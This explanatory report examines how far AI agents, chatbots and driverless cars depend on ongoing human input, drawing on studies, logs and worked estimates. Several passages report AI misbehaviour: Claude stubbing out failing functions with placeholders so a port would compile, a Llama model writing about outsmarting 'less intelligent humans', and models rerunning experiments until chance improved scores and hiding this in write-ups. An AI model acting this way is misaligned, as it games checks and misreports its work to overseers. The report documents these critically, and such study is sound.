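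Checkable tasks also leave out much of what people contribute. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, agents do substantially worse when their work is scored as a whole rather than only by an automatic check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR also had models design new AI evaluations in its November tests, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of employees. This shows that a person still has to do some of the work, but not how much, which could be anything from ten minutes of editing to most of the job.

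METR has begun to try a method that comes closer to measuring how much AI agents rely on people. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants each had eight hours of active working time to make the same training program run faster, with either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5, assigned at random. The Fable 5 group matched the Opus 4.6 group's eight-hour result after about 4.4 hours, so the newer model replaced about 45% of the human time needed for that result. This was a pilot on one task, but unlike usage logs, the design keeps the task fixed and counts only the time people spend working.

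### Porting Bun with one engineer

In May 2026, Jarred Sumner used Claude to translate Bun, a widely used tool for running JavaScript programs, from the programming language Zig to Rust. Bun had 535,496 lines of Zig. According to Sumner's *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), the translation took 11 days, with up to 64 copies of Claude running at once. Sumner works at Anthropic, which owns Bun, and had early access to Fable 5.

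Sumner did much more than type the request:

1. He spent about three hours working out with Claude how patterns in Zig should look in Rust. Claude wrote the results up as a guide for the other copies, and he read it over.
2. He tried the process on 3 files before starting on all 1,448. One copy of Claude translated each file, two others looked for mistakes, and a fourth made the corrections.
3. For most of the 11 days he read the output, looked for problems, and had Claude change the instructions that produced them.
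4. At the end he checked that the tests were really running, tried the program himself, and merged the new code.

Sumner estimates that the port would have taken three engineers about a year by hand. At 230 working days a year, his 11 days come to less than 2% of that labour. But his share of the hours is a poor measure of how much the agents needed him, because he corrected two faults that could each have spoiled the whole port if nobody had noticed. About two minutes into the full run, copies of Claude began using commands that interfered with each other's work, and he had the instructions changed to forbid them. Later, when he wanted the code to compile, Claude replaced functions that had errors with empty placeholders. He told the reviewing copies to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to justify it, and the problem stopped within hours.

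Another copy of Claude might have noticed, but nobody ran the port without Sumner to find out. The work cost around $165,000 at Anthropic's list prices, so few people would pay to repeat it just to see whether it fails without him. A cheaper test would restart the agents from a copy of the code saved just before one of his interventions and let them work for a few hours without that intervention.

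The port also suited agents unusually well. The old program specified what the new one should do, and Bun already had a test suite with more than a million checks that worked with either language. Both were a stock of human work built up over several years, while Sumner's supervision was the flow of new input. The tests still missed some of the port's 19 known regressions, or faults that the old version didn't have, all of which have since been fixed. A team building something new would have no old program or existing tests to work from, so its agents would probably need much more direction.

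### Remote staff behind automated services

Driverless cars also combine software with human help. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 remote assistants were on duty worldwide at any time in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or about one for every 43 vehicles. The assistants don't watch the cars continuously. When a car's software is uncertain what to do, it sends them a question and can use or reject the answer.

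With seventy people on duty at all times, staff work a total of 11,760 hours a week. Waymo provides over 400,000 rides a week, so this comes to less than 1.8 minutes of staff time per ride, including time spent waiting for questions. A taxi driver is there for the whole ride, so Waymo has replaced nearly all of the driver's labour.

The ratio doesn't show how many rides would fail without the assistants. For that we'd need to know how often cars ask for help and how often they could have managed alone. Senator Edward J. Markey's office asked seven companies how often remote staff intervene, and all seven refused to say, according to its report *Remote Back Seat Operators*.

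The loss also depends on what the evaluator measures. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, says that if nobody answers one of Aurora's driverless trucks, it should make a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway. Dependence might then be close to zero if the evaluator measures safety, but it would be higher if they measure deliveries, because the parked truck hasn't completed its delivery.

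One company, Motional, gave Markey figures for change over time. It wrote that help with unusual stationary obstacles fell from about 90% of remote interactions in 2022 to about 6% now. The cars have probably improved at getting around obstacles, but the falling share doesn't show whether they request less help overall. If 90 out of 100 requests in 2022 were about obstacles and the number of other requests stayed at 10, the total would now be about 11. If other requests grew from 10 to 94, the total would still be 100.

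Human help can also make the result worse. Markey's office cites a federal investigation that found a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant. The companies had said their software would ignore dangerous advice. Koopman argues in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* that a car asking for help could count, for some tens of seconds, as one that a human must supervise. That matters for the law, but an evaluator can measure whether the assistant's answer changed the trip without deciding who was driving.

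#### When the company hides the workers

Some products have relied on far more human labour than their makers admitted. In April 2025, US prosecutors charged Albert Saniger, founder of the shopping app Nate, with fraud. Saniger had told investors that Nate used AI to complete purchases on shopping websites. Prosecutors alleged that its automation rate was effectively zero and that contractors, many in the Philippines, placed the orders by hand.

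If the allegation is true, dependence on those workers was close to 1, and customers who received their orders had no way to tell. A business buying an "automated" service should ask how many staff hours go into every thousand completed tasks. Better still, it could have the vendor disconnect the staff for an hour during a trial.

### When fewer interventions don't mean less need

Even in an accurate log, the interruption rate can fall because the mix of users has changed, not because the agent has. Suppose half of all turns come from experienced users, who interrupt 9% of the time, and half from new users, who interrupt 5% of the time. The overall rate is 7%. If new users' share of turns rises to 80%, the rate falls to 5.8%, although nobody has changed their behaviour. Claude Code's user base doubled between January and mid-February 2026, and Anthropic thinks this may help explain why the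 product's longest turns got shorter around then. Following the same users over time avoids this problem, but they will still become more skilled, which may also affect the rate.

The tasks people give agents also change. Between October 2025 and April 2026, the share of Claude Code sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%, and the estimated value of the average session rose by 27%. If people give an agent bigger jobs, the number of interventions per session can stay the same even though the agent needs less help for each piece of work. If they split a job into shorter sessions, the number can fall even though the agent needs as much help as before. An evaluator should therefore count interventions per unit of work, such as each hour the work would have taken a skilled person, or repeat a fixed set of tasks every few months.

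A system may also send fewer cases to people because the staff are too busy. Wang and Rachev model a service that sends a case to human experts when the risk of an automated mistake is above some threshold. As the queue gets longer, the best policy is to raise the threshold and accept more mistakes, because delays are harmful too. A bank that doubled its caseload without hiring more reviewers would send a smaller share of cases to people, even if its software were no better. To tell whether the software has improved, the evaluator needs the error rate on the cases that no person reviewed.

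Session logs miss human work done after the session ends, such as code review. Amplifying's *Coding Agents* (2026) examined 230 changes that agents proposed and larger public software projects accepted in May and early June 2026. Someone other than the author had formally reviewed 55.7% of them. The share was 87.5% for Cursor and 33.3% for Claude Code, but the sample covered six agents, so each agent's figure rests on about 40 changes on average. The other 44.3% of changes had no such review, but the person directing the agent may still have read the code before accepting it.

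Researchers need a model to classify hundreds of thousands of sessions, and the model's mistakes can be systematic. Anthropic checked some of its June classifications against automatic records, which showed code changes in more than 90% of the sessions labelled as writing or changing code. No such record exists for who made a decision or how expert a user was, and the sessions may be too long and complex for people to label reliably. Anthropic found that its classifiers agreed with a stronger model on most sessions, but two models can share the same mistake.

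The June study also left out sessions that run without a user present, which Anthropic says are a substantial share of activity. The 70% share of planning decisions made by people is therefore an average over only the sessions with a user present.

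## Two worked assessments of whole systems

Published tests usually cover one channel and one kind of task, but a buyer or a regulator needs a figure for a whole product. An evaluator therefore has to combine several results and fill the gaps with assumptions. It helps to label every number as measured or assumed, where "measured" means that a published test produced it, perhaps on a different product.

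### A chatbot that answers questions

Suppose a general-purpose chatbot loses all access to new writing overnight. Some requests, such as a question about yesterday's election, need fresh facts. For these, the evaluator can use a dependence of 0.51, from the BBC news test by Suzgun and colleagues. Other requests, such as help with a cover letter, barely need new pages, so assume a dependence of 0.05. If 20% of requests need fresh facts, then

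$$D = \underbrace{0.20}_{\text{assumed}} \times \underbrace{0.51}_{\text{measured}} + \underbrace{0.80}_{\text{assumed}} \times \underbrace{0.05}_{\text{assumed}} \approx 0.14.$$

The chatbot would lose about 14% of its advantage over the baseline before its developer had time to respond. The table shows how the total changes with the two assumptions.

| Requests that need fresh facts | Other requests: 0 | Other requests: 0.05 | Other requests: 0.10 |
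|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.12 |
| 20% | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.18 |
| 50% | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.31 |

The mix of requests has the largest effect. With 0.05 for other requests, the total nearly quadruples as the share needing fresh facts rises from 5% to 50%. Replacing 0.51 with 0.88, the highest figure from the tests on very recent news, raises the 20% result only from 0.14 to 0.22. The assumed 0.05 also matters when few requests need fresh facts, accounting for about two-thirds of the total at a 5% share.

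#### Checking the assumptions

The evidence suggests that dependence is small for other requests, but it doesn't establish a value of 0.05. *Characterizing Web Search in The Age of Generative AI* (2025) compared two versions of GPT on simple questions about unchanging facts. Both answered every question correctly, though one never searched and the other searched on 98% of the questions. *Search Arena* (2025) found that adding search did no harm in ordinary chat and may have helped.

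The 20% share is harder to check. Amani and colleagues found searches in about 6% of exchanges with ChatGPT, which would give a total of 0.08. But Goodwin's *One in five ChatGPT clicks go to Google* reports a Semrush finding that ChatGPT searched on 34.5% of queries, down from 46% in late 2024, which would give 0.21. Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Study* reports research by OpenAI and Harvard in which 24% of use was information-seeking, but many such questions have answers that haven't changed for years.

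None of these figures directly measures how many requests need fresh facts, and search rates also depend on the model. A better method is to have people label a random sample of requests by whether the answer depends on something published after the model's knowledge cutoff. If 20% of 400 sampled requests did, the margin of error would be about 4 percentage points, which would change the total by only 0.02.

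The calculation also assumes that the chatbot normally does equally well on both kinds of request. If it doesn't, each kind should count in proportion to its normal advantage over the baseline:

$$D = \frac{\sum_i w_i\,(S_i - B_i)\,D_i}{\sum_i w_i\,(S_i - B_i)},$$

where $w_i$ is the share of requests of kind $i$. In Amani and colleagues' test, GPT-5.3-chat's average accuracy was 2.50 points above the minimum grade on prompts where it searched and 2.97 points above it where it didn't. Using these advantages lowers the total from 0.14 to 0.13, so this assumption matters much less than the mix.

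### A coding agent

A coding agent depends on several channels, and their importance changes over time. The agent assessed here is directed by engineers at a software company and scored by the share of tasks it completes, with a baseline of zero. Each figure is for cutting one channel alone. The one-day figures show immediate dependence, and the one-year and three-year figures show adapted dependence.

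| Channel | A day | A year | Three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction by users | 0.15–0.55 (measured) | 0.10–0.50 (assumed) | 0.05–0.45 (assumed) |
| Fresh content | 0–0.10 (measured) | 0.05–0.20 (assumed) | 0.10–0.40 (assumed) |
| Paid training data | 0 (by definition) | 0–0.15 (assumed) | 0–0.35 (assumed) |
| Corrections used in training | 0–0.01 (assumed) | 0–0.15 (assumed) | 0–0.25 (assumed) |

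The measured ranges come from other agents and are approximate. The assumed ranges are rough judgments, and an evaluator with better data should replace them.

#### Direction

Direction here means everything the user contributes after the first request. The range for a day is based partly on the success rates of novice and more experienced Claude Code users, which differ by about 16% on a loose measure of success and by about half on a strict one. Novices still give some direction, so the loss with no direction could be larger.

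An experiment gives a similar figure. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) gave agents 500 real software problems in three versions: the full description, a short summary, and the summary with a simulated user who could answer questions. Agents that could ask questions solved up to 74% more problems than agents with the summary alone. Taking the answers away would therefore reduce the number of problems solved by a fraction of up to $0.74/1.74$, or about 0.43.

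That experiment required the agents to ask questions, which they rarely did otherwise, and a person can't help if the agent never asks. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, removed essential facts from database tasks and let agents ask for them. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 90.7% of the tasks when it had all the facts from the start, but only 39.3% when it had to work out what to ask.

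After a day, direction is the most important human input because it affects the agent's current task. It seems to matter most when something goes wrong. Anthropic found that, among sessions that hit trouble, 15% of those led by experts reached verified success, compared with 4% of those led by novices.

Better agents may need less direction. *SWE-Together* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) replayed real coding sessions with simulated users and found that stronger agents generally completed more of the work with fewer corrections. The top of the range in the table falls only slowly because users also tell the agent what they want, which even a very capable agent can't always infer.

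#### Fresh content

*DoGBench* (2026) asked coding agents to write documentation for software changes. Three scored 2.0–3.7 points lower on changes made after their knowledge cutoffs than on earlier ones, a loss of 5–11%. The margins of error include zero, but also losses of between a fifth and a third or slightly more, so 0–0.10 is only the most likely range. The loss should grow as programming tools change, though an agent that can run code will find some of the changes itself.

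#### Training data and corrections

Losing the experts who produce training data does not lower the agent's performance after a day, because their work affects only later models. Suppose the agent now completes 60% of its tasks, and in a year would complete 80% with new expert data but 76% with substitutes. Dependence after a year is then $4/80$, or 0.05, even though the agent would still improve without the experts.

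User corrections can reach a model sooner. Cursor's coding model would miss about five updates in a day without them, and each update probably does very little. But if a year of updates raised the share of edits that users kept by 19%, for example, losing that gain would mean a dependence of 0.16.

#### When two channels substitute for each other

Adding up a column of the table doesn't give total dependence. The upper figures for three years sum to 1.45, but an agent can't lose more than 100% of its completed tasks.

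The sum can also be too low when one input can substitute for another. Suppose the agent is using a payment library that changed last month, and it can learn about the change from either new documentation or an engineer.

| What the agent has | Tasks completed out of 100 | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Documentation and direction | 60 | |
| Direction only | 54 | 0.10 |
| Documentation only | 48 | 0.20 |
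| Neither | 24 | 0.60 |

The separate losses add up to 0.30, half the true loss when both channels stop.

A real ablation may also find no effect because the system has a substitute for the removed input. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) varied whether and how agents received a project's context files, which contain instructions and background information. This made no measurable difference to correctness on 17 real tasks, although the study could not rule out effects of up to 10–15 percentage points. The paper attributes the agents' failures to poor programming rather than missing knowledge. Since the agents could still read the code, the result doesn't show how much the files would matter if the code were unavailable or badly written.

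### What to record

Other people can check or update an assessment only if the evaluator records how they made it. For the two examples, the record would look like this:

| Entry | Chatbot | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| System and version | Hypothetical chatbot with search; scores from products tested in February 2026 | Hypothetical agent directed by engineers; results from several existing agents |
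| Channel and cut | Fresh content; search switched off | Each of the four channels, cut separately |
| Tasks and weights | News questions for 20% of requests; no direct test for the other 80% | Coding sessions, software problems and documentation tasks; not weighted to match one company's work |
| Baseline | Random guessing on the news questions | No tasks completed |
| Horizon | A day | A day, a year and three years |
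| Substitutes allowed | None | None after a day; any the developer has found by the later dates |
| Uncertainty | 0.07–0.28 if 5–50% of requests need fresh facts | The ranges in the table, most of them assumed |

The weights need particular care because they can change the result. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026) studied how soon people changed code written by agents and by humans. Agents' code lasted longer than humans' code only when each set of proposed changes counted equally, regardless of size, and only for agents that people supervised. Similarly, an evaluator who counts every coding task equally could get a different result from one who weights each task by the hours of skilled work it would take.

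### Who can supply the missing figures

Outsiders can run many of the tests of immediate dependence, but they usually can't find out what a product's users ask for or what went into its training.

| Channel | What an outsider can test | What only the developer holds | What it could disclose cheaply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh content | The same questions with search on and off | The mix of requests across all users | Monthly share of requests that use search, by topic |
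| Direction | The same tasks with and without a simulated user's answers | Complete records of when and why users step in | Interventions per hour of equivalent human work |
| Paid training data | Small open models trained with and without it | The amount used, and results from retraining its own models | Yearly hours of expert work, by subject |
| User corrections | Rewrites of faulty answers with and without the user's complaint | Results from training with and without users' reactions | Size, length and margin of error of A/B tests already run |

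To assess direction, outsiders can use Vijayvargiya and colleagues' public code and data. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) describes a dataset of almost 18,000 coding sessions that developers agreed to share, and outsiders can choose realistic tasks from it. In 45.7% of turns, users corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure. An evaluator could replay a session without those messages. The developers are early adopters working on public projects, so they may not represent a company's staff.

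The disclosures in the last column need little more than counting or publishing existing results. Anthropic has already published the average number of interventions in its own staff's sessions. If OpenAI published ChatGPT's search rate with a clear definition, researchers would no longer have to choose between estimates of 6% and 34.5%. A comparison of two large models, one trained with new expert data and one with the best substitute, would be the most useful disclosure but also much more expensive.

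### The errors that change the answer most

Suppose 10 of an agent's 60 completed tasks would have failed without engineers' corrections. Counting those tasks under both direction and user corrections doubles the apparent loss from 0.17 to 0.33. The evaluator should count a correction's effect on the current task as direction, and only its effect on later models as a user correction.

**A test set unlike real use.** Trinh and colleagues kept only tasks that agents solved at most 5% of the time without human answers. This selection would make Claude Opus 4.6's dependence on the missing information at least about 0.94 on the database tasks. A test with complete instructions would put dependence on further direction near zero. Real work falls in between. *Dialogue SWE-Bench* (2026) cites a finding that 39% of the real software problems in a widely used test were too vague to determine what a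 successful solution would look like.

Complete instructions also make agents look better than they are in everyday use. *SWE-INTERACT* (Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 75 tasks, either with full instructions or with a simulated user who revealed the requirements gradually. Claude Opus 4.8 completed 50.7% with full instructions and 26.7% with the simulated user. Building tests from real sessions doesn't fully solve the problem. Wu and colleagues could turn only 109 of 11,260 sessions into repeatable tests, and they had to leave out work that depended on private passwords or live services, where an agent may be especially likely to need a person.

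**Ignoring adaptation** can overstate a system's dependence on human input. If official databases and automatic feeds restored half of what the chatbot lost on requests that need fresh facts, its total dependence would fall from 0.14 to 0.09. For training data, adaptation can even turn a measured loss into a gain. *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025) found that a model that invented its own problems from existing codebases did better throughout training than one trained on human-written problem descriptions and tests. An evaluator who removed the human-written problems without replacing them would have reported a loss, even though the developer had a better substitute.

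## Judging whether human input is shrinking or changing form

A measure of how much AI depends on human input describes one date, but a buyer signing a five-year contract or a regulator writing a rule also needs to know how that dependence is changing. One view is that models will increasingly learn from their own attempts at tasks, and developers will need people less. Another is that people stop doing each job once models can do it, then move to a harder one.

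### Three trends that can move in different directions

Disagreements about this often come from quoting different quantities. Consider an invented company that uses agents to process insurance claims.

| | First year | Third year |
|---|---|---|
| Claims processed | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Human hours | 100 | 200 |
| Spending on people | $5,000 | $10,000 |
| Spending on computing | $5,000 | $90,000 |
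| People's share of spending | 50% | 10% |
| Human time per claim | 6 minutes | 1.2 minutes |

Total human input doubled, while its share of spending fell from a half to a tenth and input per claim fell by 80%. The total rises whenever the number of claims grows faster than input per claim shrinks.

Mercor's revenue from expert data more than tripled in a year, but interventions per Claude Code session among Anthropic's staff fell by 39%. These can both be true, because the first figure is a total and the second is an amount per session. If the number of sessions grew by more than 64%, the total number of interventions also rose.

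None of these three trends measures dependence. If every claim would go wrong without its 1.2 minutes of human attention, the company depends on its staff as much in the third year as in the first.

### The case for replacement

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver, who led the work on the Go-playing program AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning, make the best-known case that AI will outgrow human data. They point out that if an expert scores a model's suggestions before anyone tries them, the model can't learn a strategy that the expert undervalues. Learning from measured results avoids this limit. A model that designs materials, for example, could learn from how strong the samples turn out to be, whatever the experts expected.

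They also argue that any fixed set of examples becomes too easy as a model improves, while the model's own attempts keep producing data at its current level. AlphaProof, a theorem-proving program from Google DeepMind, began with about 100,000 formal proofs by mathematicians and then generated 100 million more by working with a proof checker. Human proofs were therefore about 0.1% of the total, but that share doesn't show how AlphaProof would have done without them.

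Silver and Sutton still expect people to have a role. In one of their examples, a user asks for help getting fitter, the system bases its reward on measurements such as heart rate and sleep, and the user's occasional feedback adjusts which measurements it uses. A small amount of human data could then steer a large amount of learning. They also count a person's report that a cake tasted good as experience, because the person ate the cake and didn't just judge the recipe. But that report is user feedback, which is still continuing human input. Part of the shift from "human data" to "experience" would therefore consist of getting input from unpaid users instead of paid experts.

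#### How a model can set its own problems

*Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) removed human-written problems from one stage of training by having a single language model invent programming puzzles and solve them.

1. The model looks at a few earlier puzzles and writes a new one, usually a short program and an input for it.
2. Python, an ordinary programming language, runs the program and records the output, which supplies the correct answer. The software rejects programs that crash, use forbidden packages or give different outputs when run twice.
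3. The model tries to solve puzzles of three types: predicting a program's output, finding an input that produces a given output, and writing a program that fits a set of examples.
4. Python checks the answers, and correct ones earn a reward.
5. The model also earns a reward for having set a useful puzzle. If it solves the puzzle in a share $s$ of its attempts, this reward is

$$r = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } s = 0 \text{ or } s = 1,\\ 1 - s & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

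6. Training adjusts the model on both rewards, and the loop starts again.

The model receives a reward of 0.75 for setting a puzzle that it solves in two of eight attempts, and nothing for one that it always or never solves, because it has little to learn from either. Zhao and colleagues started the loop with a single example, a program that returns its input unchanged, and they say the model could have started without it.

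One of their models beat every comparable model trained on human-selected problems, but it started from a different model than its closest rival did. For each starting model, the table compares their model with the highest-scoring rival built from that same starting model, using average scores on coding and mathematics tests.

| Starting model | Before this training | Human-selected problems | Its own puzzles | Dependence on human-selected problems |
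|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 39.8 | 48.6 | 46.8 | 0.20 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Coder | 40.2 | 44.3 | 50.4 | −1.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16.0 | 20.5 | 19.2 | 0.29 |

The rival models, which trained on human problems, did somewhat better in two cases and much worse in one. The large negative value partly reflects an unfair comparison, because that rival had trained only on coding problems and most of the gap was in mathematics. Different teams also trained the rivals in different ways. Still, a developer that lost its supply of human problems could apparently recover most of the benefit.

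#### What people still supply

"Zero data" describes only this stage of training. The starting models had already learned from huge amounts of human text, and larger, more capable ones gained more from the loop. Coding models with 3 billion, 7 billion and 14 billion weights gained 5.7, 10.2 and 13.2 points, respectively. People also wrote the Python software, the rules for rejecting puzzles, the instructions for the three puzzle types and the tests used to measure the model's improvement.

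Nearly all the human input here is past work. Python already exists and doesn't have to be rebuilt for the next million puzzles, so continuing human input for this kind of training can fall close to zero. The self-play method for software agents, which beat training on human-written problem descriptions, also suggests this.

The loop works only for tasks whose results software can check. Python can determine what a program outputs, but no comparable software can judge whether a letter to a bereaved customer is tactful. Even with a perfect checker, someone has to watch what else the model learns. During training, the Llama version wrote about outsmarting "less intelligent humans", and Zhao and colleagues concluded that such systems still need oversight.

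Current models also seem poor at improving over a long series of attempts, one kind of learning that Silver and Sutton expect. Epoch AI had several models play the card game Earthborne Rangers 10 or 30 times and encouraged them to take notes and learn from their mistakes. They barely improved, and three leading models stayed far below an expert's score of 20 out of 21. This is evidence that current models learn poorly from notes, though further training on the same games might have worked.

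### The case that human work moves to harder tasks

*Ghost Work* (2019), by the anthropologist Mary Gray and the computer scientist Siddharth Suri, studies the often unseen people whose work keeps apps and websites running. Its central idea, the paradox of automation's last mile, is that when machines learn to solve a problem that only people could solve before, this creates a need for people somewhere else. An earlier post, Social Media Collective's *The paradox of automation's "last mile"* (2015), describes a "moving frontier" between what machines can and can't do.

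In content moderation, for example, once software blocks obvious spam, a platform can accept far more posts, and people have to judge the ones that might be a threat or a joke. In a Council on Foreign Relations article written during the Covid-19 pandemic, Gray says that AI falls short on such irregular, interpretive tasks without people involved.

Paid training data fits this pattern well, since the work has moved from ranking a chatbot's answers to writing medical grading criteria and acting out whole business projects. Skalnes and colleagues got weak results from model-written medical criteria, which suggests that the newer work still needs people.

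But the last-mile argument is hard to prove wrong. However much work models take over, people will still do some of it, and a defender can call that part the last mile. The argument also doesn't specify how many people the new work needs. If ten physicians replaced a thousand labellers, the work would have both changed form and shrunk. A testable version has to make a quantitative prediction, such as that total expert hours will keep rising.

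Much of the evidence for continuing demand also comes from companies that sell human data, such as Mercor. People who expect demand to shrink have interests too. According to the blog post *Era of Experience* (2026), Silver has left Google DeepMind to found a company, Ineffable Intelligence, which reportedly raised about $1 billion in its first funding. Results that go against their publisher's interests deserve extra weight. For example, Scale AI, which also sells human data, found that physicians' criteria had no clear advantage.

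### Mathematics by single prompt

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 papers with solutions or partial solutions to 372 open mathematics problems. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that OpenAI said most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) very roughly estimates the average computing cost of a result at $100 to $1,000.

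People chose the roughly 4,000 problems that OpenAI posed, and the model made progress on around 9% of them. Even if a mathematician spent 15 minutes selecting and wording each problem, that would be 1,000 hours, or less than three hours per successful result. Problems like these can occupy specialists for years, so human work per result fell sharply.

It is less clear how much guidance the prompts contained, because OpenAI published only ten of them. A hint about which method to try would be new human input, while a bare statement of the problem adds nothing to existing mathematics. OpenAI also said that one of the biggest results, on the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, did not come from its standard procedure. Leech and colleagues take this to mean that the result used much more computing, which needn't involve more human work.

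Some work moved elsewhere. Within days, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs, and 14 others needed repairs. OpenAI says in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that it consulted an advisory group of mathematicians about how to release the results, and it promises better citations and explanations in future. These are new tasks of the kind Gray and Suri would predict.

They may not last, though. About 42% of the results came with a complete proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The zeta function paper is 199 pages long, but its formal statement takes nine lines. A mathematician who trusts Lean can read those nine lines to confirm that the theorem is the intended one, and leave the rest to the computer. Human checking has therefore shrunk as well as changed form.

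The strongest remaining case for human input is that people chose the problems, but the release didn't test whether a model would have chosen worse ones. Mathematicians built up the stock of open problems over decades, and as models work through it, people or models will have to pose new ones. The Absolute Zero reward offers little help in posing good ones, because it depends only on difficulty. A puzzle that the model solves one time in eight gets a reward of 0.875 whether or not anyone cares about the answer.

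### Whether models can direct AI research

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested the choice of problems more directly by asking models which of two proposals for AI safety research was better. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers' preferences 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers. Guessing gives 50%, so replacing the researchers with the model would lose 17 of the 27 points they score above chance, a dependence of 0.63. The test had only 92 pairs, so the model's score has a margin of error of about 10 points. It also treats the experienced researchers' preferences as correct, although some of the proposals they rejected might have worked.

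In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave six models the literature up to the end of 2025 and compared more than 90,000 of the models' proposals with papers published in 2026. The proposals matched the papers' ideas only 18% as closely as the papers' ideas matched one another. They came much closer on the choice of problem than on the approach to solving it. In a blind review, experts gave the lowest ratings to proposals that resembled no human paper, which suggests that these were not generally good ideas that people had missed. The six models included small and older ones, so stronger models may do better.

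#### Better than experts at choosing experiments

The best models do very well once people have chosen the problem. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) built eight AI research tasks for *TasteVal*, such as selecting training data for a language model. A person or a model decided which experiments to run, and a separate coding agent, the same for everyone, ran them. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on one specialised chip. The standard for each task was the best attempt among 24 recruited experts.

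Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37), meaning it could reach a given result in less than half the computing time. An attempt cost $282 on average for the model, including computing, and $9,123 for an expert. On these tasks, replacing the expert with the model would save a lot of money without making the results worse.

People had still set the goal and written the scoring program, spending about 30 hours on each task. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring program in four of the tasks, the efficiency of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 times the experts' to 0.54 times. With so few tasks, the drop could be due to chance, and the experts never tried the harder version. But the drop suggests that much of the model's efficiency depends on a clear measure of success, which someone usually has to design.

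Jaffe and Sherburn also looked for original ideas. In a sample of 540 final submissions by models, none contained a component that wasn't already in the literature. None of the experts' final submissions did either, so this result is not good evidence that people remain necessary for invention. Most of the experts' submissions combined known techniques, as did the models' better ones.

#### Worse than one paper at inventing a method

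*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports a test at Epoch AI that did require invention. Two models each had 3,000 hours of chip time to develop a new training technique. The test compared their results with those of a recent human method, unseen by either model, for teaching a model from its own mistakes. After an adjustment for slower training, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's improvement. Claude Fable 5 made no real improvement. With the best earlier technique as the baseline, dependence on the human researchers was at least 0.85.

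Both models also reran nearly identical experiments until chance produced a better score, and they gave little or no hint of this in their write-ups, so someone had to check everything. Two newer models still fell short of the human method even though they had probably learned about it in training, so having the idea was apparently not the only difficulty.

This result comes from one task, and the comparison is harsh on the models because Epoch AI chose a published method that had worked, whereas most human ideas for improving training fail. A fairer test would give several researchers the same starting point and the same 3,000 hours, and count their failures too. The 0.85 measures how far the models fell behind one successful project, and the loss from replacing a typical researcher could be much smaller.

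Combining known techniques was enough to do well in *TasteVal* but not in the Epoch AI test, so the two results don't contradict each other. So far, the evidence suggests that AI can replace human work where people have already defined the problem and a good score, but that people are still needed to decide what to try or whether a result is real. The second area may be shrinking quickly, since the leading models' efficiency at choosing experiments has doubled about every three months since December 2025, according to Jaffe and Sherburn.

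### Observations that would favour each view

More computing, better models and less human time per task are consistent with both views, so evidence of those trends can't show which is right. The table lists observations that could distinguish between the two.

| What to observe | Favours replacement | Favours a move to harder tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Expert hours that developers use | They fall while models keep improving | They keep rising, increasingly for kinds of work that are new |
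| Training with and without new expert data | The gap narrows with each generation of models | The gap stays the same or widens |
| Projects that models choose | Experts value the results as much as those of human-chosen projects | Human-chosen projects keep producing more valuable results |
| Human time on a fixed set of tasks, including checking | It approaches zero | It falls for doing the work but remains for specifying and checking it |

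Spending on experts is easier to find than the hours they work, but it can mislead. Spending would fall if physicians accepted lower pay for the same hours. Rising spending isn't conclusive either, because a fast-growing industry buys more of most things. An evaluator should compare hours worked with the number of models trained or tasks completed.

The improvement also has to be in work that experts used to teach. If a developer cut its spending on physicians while its models got better at mathematics, it may simply have changed its priorities. If expert hours fell while medical answers improved, as graded by physicians who didn't supply the training data, that would be strong evidence for replacement.

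Outsiders could test whether a model chooses projects as well as people do, without any data from developers. A group of mathematicians would pick 100 open problems, a model would pick another 100, and the same model would then try to solve all 200. Other mathematicians would rate the results without knowing who had picked each problem. If the results on the model's problems were rated as highly as those on the mathematicians' problems, people would have lost the role they still had in the October papers, which was choosing what to work on.

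## How much bargaining power dependence gives people

If mathematicians are still better than models at choosing problems, OpenAI needs their help, but that doesn't mean they can demand payment for it or a say in how OpenAI uses the results. Hospitals can't run without cleaners, yet cleaners are among their lowest-paid staff.

Contributors have no bargaining power of this kind over a company that doesn't depend on them. In 2023, Canada passed a law to make large platforms pay publishers for news. Meta responded by removing news from Facebook and Instagram in Canada, while Google agreed to pay C$100 million a year. The companies probably responded differently because people expect a search engine to find news, whereas most Facebook users come for something else.

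### What else contributors need

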